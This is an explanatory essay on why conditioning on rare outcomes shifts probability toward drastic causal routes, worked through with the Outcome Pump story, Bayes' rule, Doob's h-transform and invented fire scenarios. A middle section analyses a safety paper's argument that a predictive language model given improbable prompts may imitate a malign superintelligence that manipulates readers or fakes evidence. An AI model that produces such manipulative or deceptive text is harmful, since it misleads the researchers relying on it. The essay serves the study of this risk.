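# Why conditioning on a rare outcome makes drastic causal routes the most probable

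## What it means to condition on an outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes the Outcome Pump, an imaginary machine that resets time until an outcome chosen by its user occurs. The pump conditions on that outcome. It keeps only the possible ways events could have gone in which the outcome happens, each in proportion to its original probability. When the outcome is common, the result looks unremarkable. But the ordinary ways of reaching a rare outcome nearly always fail, so a strange or violent way that nearly always works can end up with most of the remaining probability.

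In the story, the user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building with their aged mother inside. The pump does not take requests in English, so the user holds up a photograph of the mother, uses pattern-matching software to pick out her body, and sets the pump to favour futures in which she is farther from the building's centre. The gas main explodes, and the blast throws her broken body away from the building. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which someone presses it is almost certain to reset. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them. Yudkowsky then tries a patch that also resets futures in which the building's materials scatter too widely. This time the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

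Yudkowsky draws a moral about values: "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." In a note added to the essay in May 2024, he wrote that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, had expected a superintelligent machine to have great difficulty understanding human values. He called that reading false and pointed out that the example does not involve an AI. He wrote that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which bears on what one would have to get a machine to want, not on what it could understand or predict.

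The story also depends on the claim that selecting for an outcome can make a gas explosion more likely. Readers still dispute whether an explosion is the most likely way out of that building, but selecting for an outcome is standard probability theory and doesn't require a time machine.

### Running the world and keeping the successes

Statisticians call the pump's procedure rejection sampling. It runs a random process, checks whether the condition holds at the end, and, if it doesn't, discards the run and starts again. The first run to pass has the same distribution as one drawn at random from the runs that pass in a very large batch, so one can picture either a single world resetting or a million worlds side by side.

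*Conditioning*, a chapter of an online textbook on probabilistic programming, uses a small example. A program picks three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and keeps the result only if they add up to at least 2. Eight combinations are possible and four of them pass. The first digit is 1 in three of those four, so its probability of being 1 rises from one half to three quarters, although nothing has interfered with the digit itself. The chapter shows that this counting agrees with the formal definition of conditional probability wherever both apply:

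P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

In words, the probability of A given B is the share of the B cases that are also A cases.

Rejection sampling is inefficient in practice. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* has a fire-alarm model in which the user wants only the runs with smoke and no report. About 13 runs in 1,000 qualify, and the rest are discarded. The *Prologue* to a chapter on algorithms returns to the three digits and gives each only a 10% chance of being 1, so about 28 runs in 1,000 pass. If the chance is 1%, about 3 in 10,000 pass, which the *Prologue* regards as impractical. Other algorithms can compute or approximate the same distribution without rejecting so many runs, so rejection sampling can define what conditioning means even when it is impractical to run.

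If the user asks for something too unlikely, the pump's time machine breaks down before the outcome occurs. In effect, the resetting stops when the outcome occurs or the machine fails, whichever comes first. Suppose the machine fails in one run in a million. That hardly matters if the outcome occurs in 3,000 runs per million, but if it occurs once in a billion runs, failures outnumber successes by a thousand to one.

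Physicists have run an experiment that works somewhat like the pump. In *Closed timelike curves via post-selection*, Lloyd, Maccone and colleagues (2010) simulated time travel with photons by post-selection, which means keeping only the runs of an experiment that end in a specified result. No photon went back in time. Each one passed a "quantum gun", an optical plate that could flip its state and so "kill" its earlier self, and the experimenters kept only the runs whose final measurement closed the simulated time loop. In those runs the gun had misfired, and the measured probability of a kill was 0.01, with an error of 0.04. When they made the gun more accurate, they kept fewer runs, but those were still ones in which it had misfired. A related paper, *The quantum mechanics of time travel through post-selected teleportation* (2010), concludes that anything that happens under post-selection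 can also happen in ordinary quantum mechanics with some probability. Yudkowsky gives his pump the same property, since it never breaks the laws of physics.

### A million fires

Suppose the pump has a yes-or-no setting, and the user asks only that the mother be outside the building within ten minutes. The made-up figures below show 1,000,000 runs of the same fire with no request made to the pump.

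| How the run goes | Runs | Runs that end with her outside | Success rate | Share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rescuer goes in for her | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% | 66.7% |
| Nobody goes in; she is left to get out alone | 899,900 | 901 | 0.1% | 30.0% |
| The gas main explodes | 100 | 99 | 99% | 3.3% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.3% | 100% |

The *reference distribution*, or default distribution, gives the probability of everything that could happen if no one makes a request. The requested outcome is the *target*. Its probability under the reference distribution, called its *default probability*, is 3,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.3%. Each row of the table is a *route*, a class of causal histories that could lead to the target. A route's *reliability* is the probability of the target given that route. The last column gives each route's *posterior share*, which is its probability after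 conditioning on the target.

With the pump switched on, 997,000 runs drop out and the user sees one of the remaining 3,000. That run is most likely a rescue, but the probability of an explosion has risen about 330-fold, from one in 10,000 to about one in 30.

A target consists only of what the machine checks. On the forum LessWrong, a reader named quinesie proposed a safer pump that resets unless someone presses an "Accept Outcome" button within a set time. Another reader replied that this ensures a future in which the button goes down, which may not be a good future, because something could fall on the button. Likewise, in the million fires, the mother counts as "outside" whether she is on a stretcher or in pieces.

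A *drastic* route is one that is rare by default, departs far from the usual course of events and makes the target nearly certain. The explosion is drastic, and it is also *destructive* because it causes serious harm that isn't part of the target. A route can have either property without the other. If a helicopter crew on a training flight passed over, saw the mother at a window and winched her to safety, the route would be drastic but not destructive. A rescuer who drags her through the flames and leaves her badly burned has taken an ordinary route that is destructive. Conditioning can favour drastic routes because they are very likely to produce the target, but whether those routes also do harm depends on which ones the world contains.

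### Forecasting, intervening and maximising

*Conditioning* treats a forecast as conditioning on no restriction, so every run counts. For the fire, the forecast is that the mother will still be inside after ten minutes, with a probability of 99.7%. Explosions hold 3.3% of the probability given her escape, but the probability of an explosion tonight stays at 0.01% unless something actually selects on the escape.

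Intervening means setting one thing in a process by hand. *Patterns of inference*, another chapter of the online textbook, illustrates the difference from conditioning with a model in which 2% of patients have a cold. Among patients who cough, about 34% have a cold on the chapter's numbers, because colds are a common cause of coughing. But if someone makes a patient cough with irritating dust, the chance that this patient has a cold is still 2%, since the cough is no longer evidence of its usual causes. Intervening on the mother's position would likewise put her on the pavement without making the gas main any likelier to explode. Conditioning leaves her position to its ordinary causes and selects whole histories that lead there, so a request about where she stands can change the odds of a gas leak.

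Maximising is the easiest of the three to confuse with conditioning, because both favour reliable routes. A maximiser here is a procedure that picks whichever available route gives the target the highest probability. In the table, the rescuer succeeds 2% of the time and the explosion 99%, so a maximiser always picks the explosion. Conditioning multiplies each route's reliability by its default probability, which gives 2,000 successful rescues against 99 successful explosions, or odds of about 20 to 1 for the rescuer. If gas mains exploded in only one run in a billion, a maximiser would still pick the explosion, provided it could still cause one, but under conditioning the odds for the rescuer would rise to about two million to one.

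Conditioning on success can differ widely from maximising the chance of success, even when no drastic option is available. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives the example of two slot machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and a player who uses each equally often. The better machine accounts for 50.5% of the winning plays, so a player who copied those plays would choose it 50.5% of the time. That player would win 50.005% of the time, up from 50%. Always playing the better machine would give an improvement one hundred times as large.

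Russo also warns that imitating the actions in successful runs is different from reproducing those runs, because their success depended on lucky chance events as well as good choices, and copying the choices does not reproduce the luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) similarly reports that software agents trained to act as in runs with a given score may perform at levels unrelated to that score. The Outcome Pump avoids this problem because it selects the entire history, including every chance event along the way, such as the state of the gas pipes.

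### Selection by degrees

The user in Yudkowsky's story supplied a "future function" rather than a yes-or-no condition. The function gives every outcome its own probability of a reset, and the user set it so that resets became less likely the farther the mother was from the building's centre. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a coin flip has a 99% chance of triggering a reset if it lands heads and a 1% chance if it lands tails, so the odds go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. Each run is weighted by its chance of escaping the reset. A yes-or-no condition is the special case in which that chance is either one or zero. *Bayesian inference in a probabilistic program*, a programming tutorial, treats strict conditions and softer weightings as versions of one operation, which changes the probabilities of a program's possible runs.

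The grading can change which route is most probable. Yudkowsky also imagines a machine that spits out money, with a reset probability of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100. These probabilities are almost the same, but a $100 run is ten times as likely to survive as a $10 run. A similar scale for the million fires might multiply a run's chance of survival by ten for every 20 metres of distance. If the ordinary escapes leave the mother 20 metres from the centre and the explosions throw her 60 metres, each explosion counts for a hundred ordinary escapes. The 99 explosions then weigh as much as 9,900 ordinary escapes, against 2,901 for everything else, and their share rises from 3.3% to about 77%.

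Steeper grading would push the selection closer to maximising distance, whatever the default odds. Yudkowsky remarks that a nuclear weapon would do even better than a gas main. A yes-or-no target can produce the same 77% share of explosions without grading if ordinary escapes succeed a hundred times less often. That leaves about 29 ordinary escapes and the same 99 explosions.

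## How Bayes' rule shifts probability to the routes that nearly guarantee the outcome

The explosions' share of the successes can grow even if the gas main becomes no more dangerous, because ordinary escapes become rarer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities once an event has occurred, shows when this share grows and by how much.

### Prior times reliability

A route's *prior* is its probability under the reference distribution. The prior times the route's reliability is the probability that events take that route and reach the target.

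If the routes don't overlap and between them cover every possibility, the products for all the routes add up to the target's default probability. A route's posterior share is its own part of that total:

posterior share = (prior × reliability) / (sum of prior × reliability over all routes)

For the explosions in the million fires this is (0.0001 × 0.99) / 0.003, or 3.3%, as counting gave.

The routes must cover every possibility, a condition that is easy to forget. Leaving a route off the list adds its share of the probability to the remaining routes, so the list needs an entry for everything else.

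To compare two routes, divide one share by the other. The sum cancels, which leaves the odds form of the rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of reliabilities

Before conditioning, the odds of an explosion relative to rescuers are 1 to 1,000. Explosions are 49.5 times as likely to produce the target, and multiplying the odds by 49.5 gives the figure of about 1 to 20 found earlier. The calculation doesn't depend on the other routes or on how rare the target is overall.

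A drastic route's share of the probability therefore grows only when a harder request cuts the ordinary routes' reliability by a larger factor than it cuts the drastic route's. If every route's reliability falls by the same factor, the outcome becomes rarer but each route's share stays the same.

### The crossover point

In a sturdier building, again with made-up figures, the gas main explodes in 1 run in 100,000, and nine in ten explosions put the mother outside. All other runs count as one ordinary route. The owner keeps fitting stronger locks, which make ordinary escapes rarer but don't affect explosions. The table gives the number of successes in a billion runs.

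| Ordinary success rate | Ordinary successes | Successful explosions | Target's default probability | Explosions' posterior share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99,999,000 | 9,000 | about 1 in 10 | 0.009% |
| 0.001 | 999,990 | 9,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.00001 | 10,000 | 9,000 | about 1 in 53,000 | 47% |
| 0.0000001 | 100 | 9,000 | about 1 in 110,000 | 99% |

The *crossover point* is the ordinary success rate at which the two routes are equally probable given the target. Write p for the drastic route's prior, r for its reliability and s for the ordinary success rate. The ordinary route has a prior of 1 − p, so the products are equal when (1 − p) × s = p × r, which gives

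s = p × r / (1 − p)

When p is small, this is almost exactly p × r. Here it is 0.00001 × 0.9, or 9 in a million. The rate in the third row of the table is just above that, so the explosions have slightly less than half of the probability.

Most of the change happens close to the crossover. As the ordinary success rate falls from ten times the crossover rate to a tenth of it, the drastic route's share of the probability rises from about 9% to about 91%. Further from the crossover, a hundredfold drop can change the share very little, as in the first two rows of the table, where the explosions' share rises from almost zero to just under 1%.

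The target's default probability, by contrast, falls only by about half between the last two rows, even though ordinary success becomes a hundred times less likely. As long as explosions happen that often and work that well, the target's probability cannot fall below 9 in a million, however good the locks are.

### A lucky route in between

Suppose a fire crew with cutting gear happens to drive past on one night in 1,000, and gets the mother out on one in 20 of those nights. The locks are at their strongest, so all the other routes together succeed once in ten million runs.

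| Route | Prior | Reliability | Successes per billion runs | Posterior share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fire crew is passing | 0.001 | 0.05 | 50,000 | 85% |
| The gas main explodes | 0.00001 | 0.9 | 9,000 | 15% |
| Everything else | 0.99899 | 0.0000001 | 100 | 0.2% |

The explosion is 18 times as reliable as the crew, but the crew is 100 times as common. Making the explosion perfectly reliable would raise its share of the probability only from 15% to about 17%. A route that already works nine times out of ten can gain very little from being more reliable, whereas priors can differ by many powers of ten.

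A drastic route can also be the most probable one even if it doesn't nearly guarantee the outcome. Without the fire crew, an explosion that worked only one time in 20 would still account for 500 of the 600 successes, or 83% of the probability.

After conditioning on the target, a drastic route holds more than half of the probability exactly when its prior times its reliability exceeds the sum of the same products for all other routes. Reliability cannot exceed one, so the drastic route's prior must at least be greater than that sum. For the same reason, conditioning can multiply a route's probability by at most one divided by the target's default probability.

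A route can be the most probable one without accounting for most of the successes, because the ranking depends on how finely the alternatives are divided. If we split the passing fire crew into ten different crews, each present one night in 10,000, each crew supplies 5,000 successes, and the explosion, with 9,000, becomes the most probable route. It still accounts for only 15% of the successes, and the fire crews account for the other 85%.

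### Telepathy, witnesses and prime numbers

The same calculation applies when someone learns that something improbable has happened and asks how it happened. In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, part of chapter 5 of his textbook *Probability Theory*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes analyzes an experiment, reported in 1954, in which Gloria Stewart guessed cards with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. Over 37,100 trials, chance predicts about 7,420 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 77. She reportedly got 9,410 right, 25.8 standard deviations above that prediction.

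If chance and telepathy were the only possible explanations, the probability of telepathy would be a decimal beginning with more than 100 nines. Jaynes still doesn't believe in it, because that calculation omits other routes to the same results. Someone may have made mistakes in the records, Mrs Stewart may have used a small mirror, or the researchers may have left out her bad days or invented the whole thing. He calls all of these deception, intentional or not.

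Deception could produce the report about as easily as telepathy could, so their relative probability depends mainly on their priors. Jaynes put his prior for extrasensory perception at about 1 in 10 billion, and he considered every form of deception more likely than that. Telepathy would be the more probable explanation only if its prior exceeded those of all the forms of deception combined. A higher score would make chance less probable, but most of that probability would shift to deception rather than telepathy.

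Jaynes calls this general pattern the resurrection of dead hypotheses. Nobody suspects fraud when a subject guesses 7,430 cards correctly, but an extreme enough result makes fraud a serious possibility. The suspicion can be wrong. He recalls that educated people dismissed meteorites as folklore until stones fell at Laigle in 1803. He and a colleague met similar disbelief when they announced a method of signal analysis that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. They overcame it by giving away their programs so that doubters could test the claim on data they chose. A false claim would rarely have survived such tests, so the reliability of the deception route fell sharply.

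Police line-ups are an example with measured error rates. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, ask what to conclude when every witness picks the suspect. Drawing on an experiment with simulated crimes, they assume that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assume that 1% of line-ups have a hidden fault, such as nobody else fitting the description, which makes each witness pick the suspect 90% of the time whether he is guilty or not. Before any witness speaks, the probability that he is guilty is 50%. These inputs give the following results.

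| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | Probability that the line-up was biased | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 79% |
| 3 | 9% | 94% |
| 5 | 24% | 88% |
| 8 | 62% | 69% |
| 13 | 96% | 52% |

The probability of guilt peaks at three witnesses, below 95%. After that, each new identification is stronger evidence that the line-up is biased than that the man is guilty, so the probability of guilt falls back towards its starting value of 50%. If only 1 line-up in 10,000 is biased, the peak comes at five witnesses, and ten matching identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

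A biased line-up produces thirteen identifications only about a quarter of the time, but a fair line-up with a guilty suspect produces them about once in 5,000 tries, and that gap more than outweighs the rarity of bias. The model is crude, since it makes bias all or nothing and applies it to every witness alike. Gunn and colleagues suspect, though, that bias rates of 1% or less are too optimistic. They also find some statistical sense in an ancient Jewish law that freed a defendant if all the judges, 23 in most capital cases, found him guilty.

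Gunn and colleagues give an example from cryptography, the Rabin-Miller test, which checks whether a large number is prime. A composite number, one with smaller factors, passes each round with a probability of at most one quarter, so its chance of passing 64 rounds should be at most 1 in 2^128. But one flipped bit in the computer's memory can make the program accept composite numbers, and they estimate the chance of such a flip at 2.6 in 10 trillion over a month. If an adversary submits a composite that passes each round as often as the theory allows, then from the 21st round on, a faulty computer is a likelier explanation for its success than luck.

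More rounds of the test hardly reduce the risk, which ends up more than 2^80 times as large as the mathematics alone implies. Error-correcting memory reduces it by lowering the prior probability of the fault.

### From chess games to a threshold

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) applies this reasoning to language models. It treats such a model as a predictor of the text that the world produces, so prompting the model means conditioning on some text having appeared. Its simplest example is a request for an exceptionally strong game of chess. Such a game most likely came from exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a machine by 2022. Chess programs had become more common, which raised the prior probability of the machine route, and much stronger, which raised its reliability.

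Imitating a chess program is harmless. The danger described in the paper comes from requests for things like a full solution, published one year from now, to the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue what people want from them). Human researchers are very unlikely to find one by then. A malign superintelligence, meaning a hostile AI far more capable than people, is also unlikely to be around to publish something that passes for a solution and manipulates its readers. A good predictor has to compare these two small probabilities. The predictor could be dangerous without being superintelligent itself, since its best guess at what such a machine would write could do harm.

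A predictor will give some probability to a malign superintelligence already existing. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if someone conditions on an observation less probable than that, one should expect the predictor to output its guess at what the superintelligence would write. They consider conditioning on events that would hold back AI, such as a disaster that destroys the chip factories. This can make a future superintelligence less likely, but one that already exists could also fake reports of the disaster.

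The threshold is the crossover point with the drastic route's reliability set to one. Hubinger and colleagues defend that value in a footnote, arguing that a superintelligence that knows what people will condition on can probably make the world match. They add that if the reliability is lower, the threshold falls accordingly.

The claim needs rewording so that it compares the probability that a superintelligence exists with the probability the observation would have in a world without one. The observation's total probability includes the chance that a superintelligence produces it, which sets a minimum, as the explosions did. If a superintelligence would certainly produce the observation, the observation is at least as probable as the superintelligence's existence, so its total probability could never fall below the threshold.

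### Would a superintelligence produce the observation?

We can easily calculate how much depends on the footnote. Suppose, for illustration, that a predictor gives a malign superintelligence a prior of 1 in 1,000, and that the observation has a probability of 1 in 10,000 without one.

| Probability that the superintelligence produces the observation | Its posterior share | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|
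| 1 | 91% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 50% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 9% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 1% | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

Each tenfold loss of reliability lets a user ask for something ten times rarer before the superintelligence takes over.

There is reason to expect a reliability well below one, because the formula averages it over all malign superintelligences, and Hubinger and colleagues say that probably not all of them would care about fooling the people who query the model. They are right that the danger is present as long as some do. But if one in a hundred would try, the average is about 0.01 even if those that try always succeed.

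The superintelligence must also know what to fake. A record of 20 coin flips has a probability of about 1 in a million, far below the assumed prior of 1 in 1,000. But conditioning on that record shouldn't lead us to conclude that a superintelligence wrote it, because a machine that doesn't know which sequence someone will ask for is no more likely to produce it than the coins are. The same is true of almost any page of ordinary prose, whose exact wording is far less probable than 1 in a million. If we applied the threshold without its footnote, we would wrongly conclude that a superintelligence probably wrote nearly every long prompt.

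Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make a related point against a different argument, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put forward in 2016. In that argument, intelligent beings outside our view broadcast made-up observations, hoping that some predictor will take the beings for the source of its data and copy their well-timed "mistakes". Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings are very unlikely to hit on the right world and the right place within it. They add that an ordinary explanation of the data must specify the place too, so that difficulty gives the beings no advantage. The explanation involving the beings must also assume that they exist and choose to broadcast.

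A superintelligence inside our own world has a much easier task. It doesn't have to guess which planet the data came from, and it could read what researchers have published about the questions they plan to ask. But any difficulty it shares with a human author still cancels out of the odds. Suppose a request specifies a title that a human author would choose once in a million times. If the superintelligence would also choose it once in a million times, the observation becomes a million times rarer but the odds stay the same. If the superintelligence knows the title in advance, it can use it, and the odds shift in its favour by a factor of a million.

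So the premise is most plausible for requests that a machine could anticipate, such as a full solution to alignment, and weak for requests that are improbable merely because they are detailed. The odds form handles both cases because it depends on how much more likely a superintelligence is to produce the text than ordinary sources are, while the simple threshold depends only on how rare the text is.

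Other routes also take a share of the probability, as the fire crew did. Hubinger and colleagues discuss several of them as separate problems. A post called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" might be an April Fools' joke. A predictor given a sufficiently unlikely text may treat it as a prompt somebody typed to get an answer, or as its own earlier output. It might also place the text in a world where alignment research is simply further along than in ours, which Hubinger and colleagues say could limit how strange the predictions become. The solution might also come from an aligned superintelligence.

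Jokes and prompts are common, and they can match a title as well as a superintelligence could. In the example above, suppose the superintelligence produces the observation one time in ten, which gives it a 50% share of the probability. If we add a joke with a prior of 1 in 100 that matches the observation half the time, the joke's share is about 96% and the superintelligence's falls to about 2%.

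Hubinger and colleagues would rule out jokes by conditioning on more observations, such as news coverage from reliable sources and cryptographically signed statements from researchers who have checked the work. Few jokes would pass those checks, but a real solution might pass them all, and so might a superintelligence that can fake whatever people look at. Once the jokes are gone, the superintelligence's share in the example returns to 50%.

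## How conditioning changes each step along the way

The shares in the last section belong to whole routes, such as a joke or an explosion. Bayes' rule also gives the odds at every moment on the way to the target. For that we need a *state*, which is a full description of how things stand now. Write h(x) for the probability of reaching the target from state x under the reference distribution. If the next state could be y, Bayes' rule gives

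P(y next | x now, target reached) = P(y next | x now) × P(target | y) / P(target | x)

The last two terms are h(y) and h(x), so

conditioned probability of a step = original probability × h(next state) / h(present state)

Mathematicians call this Doob's h-transform. Bloemendal (2010), in *Doob’s h-transform*, describes it informally as "just Bayes' rule". A step that doubles the chance of success becomes twice as likely, and the probability of a step that makes success impossible falls to zero.

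The state must contain everything that affects the future. When the outcome has a deadline, that includes the current time, so *Sampling rare trajectories using stochastic bridges* (2021) writes the ratio as h(y, t+1) / h(x, t). The new probabilities still add up to one because h(x) is the average of h over the possible next states, weighted by their original probabilities.

When we multiply the ratios along a whole successful history, every h cancels except the first and the last. The first is the target's default probability, and the last is 1 because the history has reached the target. The history's conditional probability is therefore its original probability divided by the target's default probability. This is the fraction of successful runs that would follow this history if we ran the world many times.

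Bloemendal considers a gambler who bets $1 at a time on a fair coin until they have $M or nothing. The chance of reaching $M from $i is i/M, so the chance of winning the next bet, conditional on reaching $M, is ½ × (i + 1)/i. With $1 left the gambler is certain to win the next bet, with $2 the chance is 75%, and with $100 it is 50.5%. These odds don't depend on M, so a gambler conditioned to reach a million dollars has the same odds on each bet as one conditioned to reach a thousand, as long as both hold the same amount and it is below a thousand, although reaching the larger target is a thousand times less likely. Because every bet is for $1, the game has no drastic step that conditioning could make more likely, and reaching the larger target just takes a longer run of mild good luck.

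### A rescue with a deadline

The next example is an invented fire in which a drastic step is possible. Rescuers must reach the mother's floor, force her door and carry her out, in that order. Each minute, they complete one of these three stages with probability 0.1, the gas main explodes and throws her clear with probability 0.0001, or neither happens. The target outcome is that she is outside before the deadline.

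With three minutes, the rescuers must complete a stage every minute, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. An explosion could happen in any of the three minutes, with a total probability of about 0.0003, so it accounts for 0.0003 / 0.0013, or 23%, of successes. With two minutes, the rescuers cannot finish, so every success comes from an explosion. With 20 minutes, the chance of completing at least three stages is about 0.323. The chance of an explosion is about 0.0018, a little under 20 × 0.0001 because the rescuers sometimes finish first, so explosions account for about 0.6% of successes.

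| Deadline | Rescues per million runs | Explosions per million runs | Target's default probability | Explosions' posterior share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 322,700 | 1,810 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 70,200 | 985 | 7% | 1.4% |
| 5 minutes | 8,560 | 499 | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| 3 minutes | 1,000 | 300 | 0.13% | 23% |
| 2 minutes | 0 | 200 | 0.02% | 100% |

Changing "within 20 minutes" to "within three" in the request makes the target about 250 times rarer. Most of the lost probability comes from rescues, which need several things to go right in turn. Cutting the deadline from ten minutes to five halves the number of explosions that happen in time but leaves only about an eighth of the rescues.

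To find the odds minute by minute, we need h for every combination of stages left and minutes left. It is 1 once she is outside and 0 if time runs out first. Working backwards from there,

h(k stages, r minutes) = 0.0001 + 0.1 × h(k − 1, r − 1) + 0.8999 × h(k, r − 1)

*Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers* (2026) uses the same kind of recursion for programs that must find a mathematical proof within a fixed number of steps. Here are the results for the first minute of the three-minute fire, where h starts at 0.0013.

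| What happens in the first minute | Original probability | h afterwards | Multiplied by | Conditioned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rescuers complete a stage | 10% | 0.0102 | 7.8 | 78.5% |
| The gas main explodes | 0.01% | 1 | 769 | 7.7% |
| Neither | 89.99% | 0.0002 | 0.15 | 13.8% |

As with whole routes, conditioning can multiply a step's probability by at most 1/h(x), and only a step that makes the target certain reaches that limit. The explosion reaches it, but completing a stage becomes far less favored because two more stages have to follow. A step that guarantees success gains less when success is already likely. With 20 minutes left, the same explosion becomes only about three times as likely.

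Irreversible steps have an advantage here because later events can't undo the success. Suppose the machine checked her position only at the deadline, and one in ten people who were carried out went back in before then. After a rescue, h would be 0.9, while after a fatal explosion it would still be 1.

### Why the process looks purposeful

Some irreversible steps rule out the outcome. *The Doob-h transform*, a university web page, describes a random walk on a grid that contains a target and some walls. The walk stops for good when it hits either, so h is 1 at the target and 0 at the walls. When conditioned on reaching the target, the walk never hits a wall, and it avoids a round obstacle in the middle of the grid.

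Bloemendal writes that, for processes that move continuously, "conditioning just adds a drift in the direction of increasing h". If a randomly drifting particle must be at a given point at a given time, the added drift equals the distance left divided by the time left, which is the average speed needed to arrive on time. This drift rises if the particle falls behind.

Nothing has to calculate h to produce this behaviour. The Outcome Pump resets failed histories without looking ahead, and the remaining histories have the odds the formula gives. In the three-minute fire, suppose two minutes pass and the rescuers still have two or more stages to go. Only an explosion can now get her out in time, so conditioning raises the probability of one in the last minute from 1 in 10,000 to certainty. The gas main works as it always did, but the pump resets every run from this point in which the main holds.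 Someone watching would therefore see a blast at the last possible moment and might suspect that a person had timed it.

The same reasoning explains the falling beam in Yudkowsky's story. As the user's hand approaches the Regret Button, h decreases. Any event that stops the hand raises h again, and conditioning makes that event more likely in proportion to how much it raises h.

Conditioning behaves quite differently from a procedure that only blocks dead ends. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) compares the two for language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. One way to make the output obey a formal grammar is to forbid the tokens that the grammar rules out at each point and rescale the probabilities of the rest. True conditioning also weights each permitted token by the chance that the finished text will comply.

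Conditioning on escape can give very different results from only forbidding events that make escape impossible. If we ran the three-minute fire forwards under that rule, it would forbid nothing in the first two minutes, because the gas main could still explode in the third. The rescuers would work at their usual pace and complete two stages in those two minutes only 1% of the time. In nearly all the other runs, an explosion would be the only permitted event left, so about 99% of runs would end in one, compared with 23% under conditioning. The results differ because conditioning makes early progress by the rescuers much more likely, while blocking doesn't affect their progress until the third minute, when they are usually too far behind to finish.

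### Good choices and good luck

About 77% of the successful three-minute runs are rescues, and in every one of those rescues the crew completes a stage each minute. Anyone who saw only those runs would think the crew was exceptionally fast. If the same crew did the same things in a similar fire, it would still have a 10% chance of completing each stage in a minute, and would succeed in three minutes about once in a thousand tries. Conditioning selected the runs in which the doors gave way quickly, which the crew cannot control.

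Bloemendal gives an example that involves no choices. If we condition a fair die on showing six half the time in the long run and each other face a tenth of the time, its rolls behave exactly like those of a die loaded to give those frequencies. That long-run outcome has probability zero, so the conditioning is defined as a limit.

When outcomes depend on both choices and luck, copying the choices from successful histories can go badly. *You Can't Count on Luck* gives an example with three options. The first always pays 1, the second pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average overall, and the third never pays exactly 1. The players in the data choose each option equally often. The second option accounts for one-third of the games that paid 1, and selecting only those games leaves out the times it lost. A player who copies the choices in those games therefore gambles one-third of the time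 and loses 0.17 a game on average, while always choosing the first option would pay 1 every game.

Russo proves that exactly copying the choices in successful runs cannot lower the chance of success. The gambling example is consistent with this. Success there means being paid 1, regardless of the size of any losses, and copying raises the chance of success from 50% to about 83%.

*You Can't Count on Luck* also shows that copying reliably reaches a goal exactly when conditioning on the goal leaves the odds of the environment's chance events unchanged. The fire example is far from meeting this condition, because conditioning multiplies the chance of an explosion in the first minute by 769. The paper's remedy is to group histories so that luck does not decide which group they fall into, and then to condition on a group's average score. In the gambling game, an agent trained this way earned the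 full 1, while one conditioned on individual scores earned about zero.

Planning by conditioning can go wrong in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes a method that chooses an agent's actions by conditioning on every step being "optimal". The probability that a step counts as optimal falls exponentially as its penalty rises. Suppose one action always has a penalty of 1, while another has no penalty half the time and a penalty of 100 otherwise. The first counts as optimal with probability 1/e, or 37%, and the second with probability 50%. Conditioning therefore favours the second action, although its average penalty is 50.

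According to Levine, the problem is that the calculation treats the agent as if it could influence chance events, with a penalty that depends on how far it shifts their odds from the true ones. His correction holds the true odds fixed and lets only the agent's choices vary, so the gamble's average loss counts in full. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same error and correction.

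Text generation is an exception because the next state is just the text so far plus the chosen token. Russo points out that copying the choices does reproduce the successful runs in this case, since the only random draws are the model's own choices of token. This holds only while success depends on the text alone. If the text is an order to a rescue crew, success again depends on the doors as well.

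Conditioning on success can pick out good choices or lucky ones, depending on how demanding the target is. Russo imagines 100 slot machines with payouts between 0 and 1. One pays close to 0.9 nearly every time, and the other 99 average 0.5 but swing between very low and very high payouts. If success means a payout above 0.9, the steady machine succeeds about 58% of the time and a typical erratic one about 20%. If the threshold is 0.99, the steady machine succeeds only 1.5% of the time and a typical erratic one about 6%, so conditioning on success favours the machines with the lower average.

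## How the danger grows as the target becomes rarer

Raising the payout threshold in Russo's last example from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the target rarer and shifts the selection from the steady slot machine to the erratic ones. A stricter target can shift the odds towards a catastrophe in the same way, up to a limit that depends on only two default probabilities.

### The amplification bound

Let C be a catastrophe, meaning any seriously harmful event, and let O be the target. Every history that contains both also contains C, so P(C and O) cannot exceed P(C). Dividing by P(O) gives

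P(C | O) = P(C and O) / P(O) ≤ P(C) / P(O)

The true figure is the bound multiplied by P(O | C), the probability that the catastrophe produces the target. It equals the bound when that probability is 1.

In the million fires, the bound on the probability of an explosion is 0.01% / 0.3%, or 3.33%, barely above the true share of 3.30%. Suppose the user asks instead for the first fire engine to have a number plate ending in 000, 001 or 002. That also happens in 0.3% of fires, so the bound is still 3.33%. But number plates are unrelated to gas mains, so the probability of an explosion stays at 0.01%, less than 1/300 of the bound.

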